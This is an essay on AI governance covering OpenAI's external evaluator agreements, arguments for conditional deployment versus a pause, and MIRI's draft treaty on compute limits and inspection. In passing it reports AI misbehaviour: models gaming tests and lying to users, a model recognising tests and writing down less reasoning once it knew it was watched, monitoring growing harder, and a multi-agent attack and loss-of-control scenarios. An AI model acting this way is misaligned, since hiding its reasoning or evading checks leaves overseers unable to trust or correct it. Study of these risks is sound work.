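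OpenAI had by then tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review its monitoring. They had deep access to code and documentation, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

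On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements also served its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement between the US president and several technology companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe some of the terms, and the commentator thezvi quotes others from OpenAI and Apollo.

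| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Its four claims about subversion in training, tests, internal use and reasoning | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly also its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; the two sides have yet to settle the scope of the monitoring assessment |
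| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks on site; no publication of results about models that stay internal; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027, covering how test results affect release decisions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

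OpenAI will let Apollo's evaluators see relevant code and training data, records of training runs, and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because supplying it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable.

The rules on publication are similar. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential. They improve on the summer's terms because readers will at least know that something is missing.

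Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Many safety researchers said that these terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's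 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He may have a grievance, but he had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that they can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally.

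The critics are right about the pledge, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI also has a legitimate worry. Channel NewsAsia reported that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That fear is a good reason to control what evaluators take away, as OpenAI did in the summer with its own devices, but a weaker reason to control what they see on the premises. thezvi, writing about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, also attributed the lack of full employee-like access to the need to protect intellectual property.

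The choice of what to assess may matter more than access to Slack. thezvi objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. Apollo's work could strengthen or refute four of the five sub-claims in the example. The fifth depends on whether staff act on alerts, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in June. Employees' messages to each other would be among the best evidence of how they handle such alerts.

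The agreements also treat missing evidence differently from OpenAI's own guidelines. The guidelines let a reviewer who finds the case incomplete stop the run. Under the agreements, if OpenAI withholds data that Apollo needs to assess a claim, Apollo can say publicly that it could not reach a conclusion, but OpenAI still decides whether staff may keep using the model.

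## The argument for deploying under conditions

Developers that keep training and releasing models on incomplete evidence need a reason to think this is better than stopping. Amodei has offered one in two essays. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Together with his views on how safety research makes progress, they give an argument with four premises:

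1. The size of the risk depends on how developers build and guard their systems, and good choices can make it low enough.
2. Safeguards improve mainly through work on capable systems in limited use.
3. Delay has victims, because medical and economic benefits arrive later.
4. A developer or country that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals.

If all four are true, developers should continue under conditions instead of halting. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has a large stake in the answer, since Anthropic had become a public company two weeks earlier.

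### Low enough risk

Amodei argues that people's choices change the odds that building AI ends in disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He concludes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

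The commentator thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he argues it does not follow that some set of choices would make a much more capable system safe. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong in time to stop.

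Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the risk could become very small, but only after many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. If he is right, Amodei's claim may not hold on the schedule companies are following, even if it holds eventually.

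Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI raised a different problem within hours of Amodei's essay. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (The Business Times). They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and no improvement in training or monitoring would meet that condition.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a 25% overall chance of an AI catastrophe and at least a 90% chance that a really good plan by careful developers would work, in an exchange that thezvi quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. These are one person's guesses, and they support only half of the premise. On his figures, good choices would cut the risk by more than half, but the remaining risk could still be close to 1 in 10, far higher than people accept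 when they fly.

A supporter of conditional deployment can reply that a developer only has to show that it can make the model at hand safe, and nobody has to settle in advance whether this is possible for every future system. A model that fails stays out of use. The premise is then much easier to defend for a model that drafts emails than for one that can break into hardened systems. If Lifland is right about superintelligent AI, properly applied conditions would block it for many years.

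### Learning from capable systems

Drug regulators can require trials that measure defined effects on health. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) considered how to judge the risk that an AI model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AI developers had nothing comparable to drug trials at the time. No such model existed to study, and there had been no incidents from which to estimate how often one might occur. He thought well-grounded answers might not be possible until dangerous systems existed, and that mature risk management could take decades.

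Some people wanted to delay AI development until then, while others wanted to delay regulation and let development go ahead without restrictions. Karnofsky found both courses unattractive because the wait could be so long. He recommended that companies develop risk management alongside their products, adopting a rough version early and revising it often, and he gave if-then commitments as the main example. He suggested that critics should worry less about how rigorous a policy was and more about how often the company revised it and whether it resolved the questions it had left open.

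Karnofsky argued for the early release of policies, not models, so his essay supports the premise only indirectly. A company could try out and revise many policies on a model it never sold.

Amodei argues more directly, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time from the pause proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate on pausing AI, includes the related argument that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in relatively simple systems, while a halt could end in a sudden jump in capabilities if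 hardware kept improving in the meantime.

Recent experience partly supports the premise. Filters against misuse have become much harder to defeat, and OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after learning from the July attack how large numbers of its agents could behave together. But this lesson came from an internal test, and OpenAI would have learned it without releasing anything to customers.

If a misaligned AI system took control, nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake and correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, and others who share his view think that developers must hit a very precise target on the first try. Lessons from weaker models might not carry over, because a model too weak to take control has little reason to reveal that it would try if it could. The commentator thezvi isn't fully convinced that alignment is this hard, but he considers the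 view very reasonable.

Amodei takes part of this objection seriously. The July attack is one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, because he fears what a more capable swarm could do. The other is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

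The same reasoning could support a halt. If current models still offer a great deal to learn, researchers could study them for years without anyone training a stronger one. To prefer pacing on this ground, Amodei must also claim that some faults appear only in more capable models. There is evidence for this, since OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. Even so, the need to learn from capable systems supports only small steps separated by long periods of study, with developers learning what they can from each step before taking the next.

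### The cost of delay

Amodei began his career as a biologist and believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year and a halt delays it by two years, 200,000 people die who would otherwise have lived.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little, because most misguided rules would only slow development. She compares fearing a permanent stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you never get warm again. Humanity can still have its cures after a halt, but not after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

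Grace's point holds for humanity as a whole, which would still get a cure after a delay, but Amodei's holds for the patients who would die before it arrived. A halt would therefore mean that some people die who could have been cured, and those who favour a halt have to argue that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to justify those deaths.

That loss is smaller than it first appears, because developers can stop training new models and keep running the ones they have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today, and that current models could transform science and medicine. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly argues that existing capabilities could drive years of innovation and economic growth once there are enough data centres. A halt in training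 delays only the benefits that require more capable models, though for the hardest diseases that may be most of the benefits.

Supporters of conditional deployment can answer that a temporary halt might never end, and people would then lose the later benefits. Grace thinks this unlikely, because people wouldn't forget about a technology that promised so much. The halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research fit her view, since they ended after about two and three years respectively. But two cases are weak evidence, and neither halt involved a worldwide enforcement system that governments might be reluctant to dismantle.

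Conditions also cause delay. If a developer spends three months testing a model before release, patients wait three months longer for whatever the model makes possible. The harm from delay therefore counts against strict safeguards just as it counts against a pause. It is a reason to make any delay as short as safety allows, but it doesn't favour either policy.

### Less careful rivals

According to Amodei, American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so he regards a six-week delay as very substantial. Rodriguez says that if a company waits, customers, investors and the best researchers may all move to a rival with a better model. Even if every company agrees that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first. She notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

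Amodei also has a positive reason for staying near the front, which he calls the Race to the Top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges a tension, since this works best for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the whole field. In thezvi's view, even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so the benefits don't justify drawing others into both the race on standards and the race on capabilities.

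Amodei applies the argument to China too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead. To protect that lead, he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against model theft and distillation. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for it.

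How damaging a halt would be depends on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it by distilling American models, adopting methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes spying. If American companies held each new model back from the public for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

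Restrictions on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they are unlikely to eliminate it. By its figures, six weeks without any American progress would erase about a fifth of the lead. A year-long halt could erase all of it, although Chinese developers would probably slow down once they had nobody to follow. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that competition with rivals is a much stronger argument against a long halt by one country than against a short one. The commentator thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the problem is manageable.

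Lifland uses the same lead to argue against Amodei. He argues that if making superintelligent AI safe takes many years, no country can do it within a lead of a few months, whatever conditions it sets at home. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

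Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a similar plan for a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff to alignment and product work. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again, so it would lose some time but would not give up the race for good. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge its rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

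### The same reason at any speed

The existence of less careful rivals could justify going much faster than Amodei wants. Alexander considers a global pause the best outcome but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to preserve a fallback in which careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. He opposes campaigns for the careful companies to stop alone, because such campaigns would damage this fallback.

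In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares the fallback with an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's plan is wise and careful in tone, but Buterin argues that its substance is the same. In both, the premises are that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and the conclusion is that the good guys should accelerate. Every company can believe it is one of the good guys, as Campos complained in his 2023 attack on the white knight clause.

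Amodei tries to prevent this use of his argument. He denies that the Race to the Top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also argues that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He thus treats rivals as a reason not to stop, but not as a reason to go at full speed. But many speeds lie between stopping and full speed, and the existence of rivals doesn't determine which is right. A company that wanted to go twice as fast as Anthropic could give the same reason, and anyone who objected would have to rely on an estimate of the risk.

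The argument also doesn't count against a halt that the rivals join. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March 2026, is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter proposes a joint American and Chinese pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, Yudkowsky and Krueger, all of whom want an international halt, and concludes that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". The supporter accepts that China might refuse an agreement or cheat on it. Those are reasons to doubt that a joint halt would work, and someone who wishes it would work can still raise them.

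Alexander has asked for a plain statement on whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, and thezvi wants Amodei to give one. Thezvi presumes he would say no. If so, rivals are not Amodei's decisive reason for opposing a pause, and his opposition must rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. His call for international coordination shows that he would welcome a joint slowdown, which is a smaller step than a joint halt.

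### Which premises the conclusion needs

Supporters of conditional deployment argue that delay postpones the benefits of AI, and that a halt by careful developers alone could let less careful ones take the lead. A supporter can accept either argument without the other. Someone who expects little from AI in medicine may still prefer that the most careful companies stay in front. A company with no competitors would still have a reason to release a safe and useful medical model this year instead of in ten years. Someone who rejected both arguments would have no reason to hurry, and even a small risk would then be a reason to wait.

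Learning from capable systems matters little where existing safeguards are good enough. It is essential for more dangerous models, unless researchers can develop adequate safeguards another way, such as through theory or work on weaker models.

The argument for deploying under conditions depends most on the claim that developers can make the risk low enough. Without it, a supporter could still argue that careful companies are less dangerous than careless ones, but that would be a case for accepting a large risk as the lesser evil. It would not support a rule that allows a model to run only when its safeguards work, because such a rule would block a model that nobody could make safe, whatever rivals did.

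Someone can accept all four premises and still think developers' current conditions are too weak, because the premises concern what good choices could achieve, and developers may not be making those choices. Rodriguez reports that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A condition that put the burden of proof on the developer would have blocked that release until the testers had better evidence.

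## The argument for a pause

A stricter condition might have delayed Astra's release, but advocates of a pause think that no condition developers can meet today would be strict enough for AI far more capable than people. They argue that people would never regain control of such a system once they lost it, and that nobody has shown that any known safeguard would hold. They also argue that competing companies will weaken the conditions they set for themselves. Advocates therefore want governments to agree on a joint halt, and believe governments could check that everyone complies.

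### No second chance

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest version of the argument, that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team published a draft treaty two months after the book came out.

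Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present that treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that humanity could probably survive most other disasters involving AI, including wars and engineered diseases. An AI system that took power permanently would be different because nobody could correct the mistake. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that did not require human survival.

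The treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Few people would deny that losing control of such a system could be irreversible. The dispute is about whether anyone will soon build one, and whether it would use that ability. A ban would prevent nothing if superintelligence is not coming. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk that it is coming and worries instead about the people who control today's AI.

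Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their argument doesn't require the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare this risk with those in the nuclear industry and others, which take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and most respondents gave a lower figure. But even a 1% chance would be far higher than the risks those industries accept, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

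### Safeguards nobody has shown to work

Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on track to control superintelligence, since they have not solved easier problems. Developers have tried hard to stop current models from gaming their tests, lying to users and answering forbidden requests, but the models still do all three. Harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

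Some of this evidence has changed since 2025. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to bypass the best filters against misuse. But these filters only address what users do, and the evidence about models' own behaviour is less encouraging. OpenAI acknowledges that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This admission is strong evidence because the company has a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

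The lack of a proven safeguard is a reason to make developers show that their systems are safe, though it does not show that a safeguard is impossible. Advocates differ on how much proof they want. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls in one place for a halt until there is broad consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely, and in another for development to resume only when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. The second standard is much harder to meet. Engineers agree that many bridges are safe, but nobody has proved that anything as complex as a large AI model is safe.

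Scher and colleagues suggest a more practical set of conditions for restarting. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Restarting would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A supporter of conditional deployment could adopt the same list as the conditions for training.

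### Promises under competition

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to stop. He quoted each company's promise to halt if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and accused all three of betraying those promises (Sanders, 2026).

The accusation is too simple. Anthropic had withdrawn its general pledge six months earlier, and OpenAI's framework lets the company continue developing a Critical model once it has specified adequate safeguards. But Anthropic's withdrawal supports Sanders' broader point, because a company is not really bound by a promise it can drop when keeping it becomes difficult.

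Scher and colleagues say the companies face a collective action problem, since none of them gains by slowing down alone. OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

The Future of Life Institute wants governments, rather than companies, to decide whether AI systems are developed and released. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls for every country to require companies to get one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it. Executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement.

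Apart from that halt, most of the measures on Aguirre's list are conditional permissions backed by law. Competition is a good reason to take the decision away from companies, but a law imposing the same conditions on all of them would do that without a halt. Advocates of a general halt must also argue that no developer could meet adequate conditions. Sanders wants a halt in any case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He has combined that proposal with one for a temporary pause on other advanced development.

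### How the draft treaty would work

A joint halt needs rules that rivals can check. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed some principles from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Under MIRI's much more detailed draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks.

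The main limit is on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may run it without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for safety tests, medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses judged safe |
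| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on a small, unmonitored cluster would be possible but very slow.

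New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility.

At the facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from using an old one. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than use does, so slow network cables would allow use but effectively prevent training. Inspectors could also measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could visit less often if the chips reliably reported their own use, but Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take another two to five years to develop.

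Limits on chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after:

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Anyone could then train it in about a week on 16 unmonitored chips. The treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much more efficient to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so keeping track of most of them may be feasible. The research ban is still the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop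 a new method in secret.

A country that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would need to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. To make up for this, the draft relies on each power's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom member countries would protect and offer asylum.

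Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never joined. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

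The threat is credible against a small country but much weaker against the United States or China, since each could veto a finding that it had broken the rules. The other country might then have to choose between accepting the violation and attacking a nuclear power, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little protection.

Scher and colleagues draw many of these provisions from nuclear treaties, but say the precedents show only that such terms are feasible, not that they will work. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. A treaty on superintelligence would have to do better, because it is premised on the idea that a single violation could be fatal.

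MIRI also wrote the draft when existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much on their own. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of that research, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, a treaty signed now would need strict rules on the use of existing models, which the draft mostly leaves out.

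### Whether governments would agree

MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such a treaty did not exist in 2025. The team outlines a gradual route in which the United States and China first issue joint declarations, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later accept limits.

At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre. The 22 countries cannot make up for an American refusal because the treaty depends on the United States and China. For now, the case that a halt could be verified is considerably stronger than the case that governments would agree to one.

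Public opinion could change this, at least in the United States. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. He also reports that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate its use.

Neither figure measures support for a pause. People who only want labels on AI-generated pictures and people who want to ban superintelligence could both say that the government does too little. A poll about a pause would have to specify what stops, for how long and whether other countries stop too, since many people might accept a joint six-month halt but reject a permanent one by their own country alone. Sanders also selected the figures to support his case, so they are better evidence of unease than of support for any particular policy.

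### A jump when the halt ends

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a halt could make AI more dangerous by allowing a "hardware overhang" to build up. The computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a ten-year halt, developers would resume work with chips that offered about 16 times as much computing power for the same money. They could use all of that improvement at once, and AI capabilities might jump faster than anyone could respond.

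Better algorithms could add much more. If hardware kept its pace and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the effective computing power per dollar after t years would grow by a factor of:

2^(t ÷ 2.5) × 3^t

| Length of halt | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 9 times | 16 times |
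| 10 years | 16 times | 59,000 times | 945,000 times |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too high, because researchers need large experiments, which a halt would prevent, to find and test many improvements. Still, the calculation shows that the objection is weak against a six-month halt but strong against a ten-year halt that stops only large training runs.

PauseAI answers that the halt should also cover relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, as MIRI's treaty would. PauseAI adds that nobody should resume training, on old or new hardware, until people know how to make AI safe. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps after the halt, so that developers would not get the whole gain at once.

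These replies work if the halt ends as planned. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, nobody would enforce the small steps, and any progress made despite the ban could be used immediately. Even with no technical progress, countries might have accumulated more chips. For this reason, MIRI's draft allows the Executive Council to limit chip production. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a long halt that ends in failure.

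### Safety research without new models

A halt could also slow the research needed to end it, since some faults may appear only in more capable models. Researchers would still have existing models to study. PauseAI would let regulators approve some larger training runs if developers could assure their safety, and the treaty allows similar exemptions.

These exemptions only partly solve the problem. A regulator who approves a larger run has to judge the new model safe before anyone has trained it, and advocates of a pause say nobody can make that judgment for very capable systems. Strict regulators will approve few of the runs from which researchers would learn the most, while lenient ones will turn the halt into ordinary conditional permission. As a fallback, PauseAI proposes increasing human intelligence with other technologies, but it does not show that any would work soon.

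Some people hope for a shorter halt, in which AI systems would do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems' work or find a way to get useful research from systems they did not trust.

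### Secret programmes

The last American company to leave the race would have a strong reason to cheat, and so would a government. PauseAI replies that frontier training needs enormous amounts of electricity and specially built facilities, which are hard to hide. It adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of chips. It expects groups without state backing to need at least a decade longer than the big companies to secretly train an AI of general human ability.

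The reply is convincing for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. By their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A run 100 times larger would take more than three years on the same chips. A secret programme could break the rules fairly easily, but it would struggle to reach the frontier unless it also found much better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also note that China is developing its own chip supply, which may weaken Western control.

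OpenAI's leaders used to consider a halt unrealistic. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might not work. MIRI's proposed treaty would require extensive surveillance of chips and researchers. Whether that is too much depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without the treaty.

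### A permanent halt and the power to enforce it

PauseAI takes seriously a worry it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that public fear might grow until all AI development became taboo, and humanity would lose both the benefits of AI and its help against other dangers. To avoid this, PauseAI proposes stating clearly the condition for ending the pause and halting only the largest general-purpose models.

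MIRI's treaty does not follow this advice very well. It has unlimited duration, and none of its 15 articles sets a restart condition. Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions separately and leave the details open. Because each Executive Council member has a veto, either the United States or China could block any loosening of the limits. The veto helps prevent the limits from being loosened out of impatience, but it would also allow one government to keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it benefited from the halt.

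The treaty would also give a few governments detailed knowledge of the world's AI chips and the people who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this, but they think the current course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

That comparison favours the treaty only if obedient superintelligence could realistically be built soon. If it is decades away, governments would gain the new powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Independent courts and narrow limits on inspectors would reduce the risk. These safeguards would be less reliable in an authoritarian country, and the treaty gives China the same standing as the United States.

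### Halting training or halting release

The objections change if governments halt only the release of new models and let companies go on training them.

| Objection | If training stops | If only release stops |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities jump afterwards | Better chips and algorithms become available to developers at once | Models keep improving inside companies, and the public receives the gains at once |
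| Safety research suffers | Researchers have only existing models and exempted runs | Developers can study new models, but most outsiders cannot |
| Secret programmes continue | Inspectors have to find hidden chips | A public release is easy to detect, but secret internal use is not |
| The halt becomes permanent | Nobody gets the benefits of more capable models | Companies could still use new models for their own research |
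| Power becomes concentrated | Whoever enforces the halt controls access to chips | Developers alone have the most capable models |

Halting releases is easier to enforce than halting training and leaves more room for research. But it does little to prevent loss of control, which can happen while a company trains a model or uses it internally, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The argument for a pause is therefore mainly an argument for halting training.

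Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China, according to Common Dreams. Society could use the time to adapt to existing AI and decide what to do next.

### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took a position between a pause and ordinary conditional deployment. They want OpenAI and its competitors to keep building more capable AI, but with limits on how far it surpasses people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

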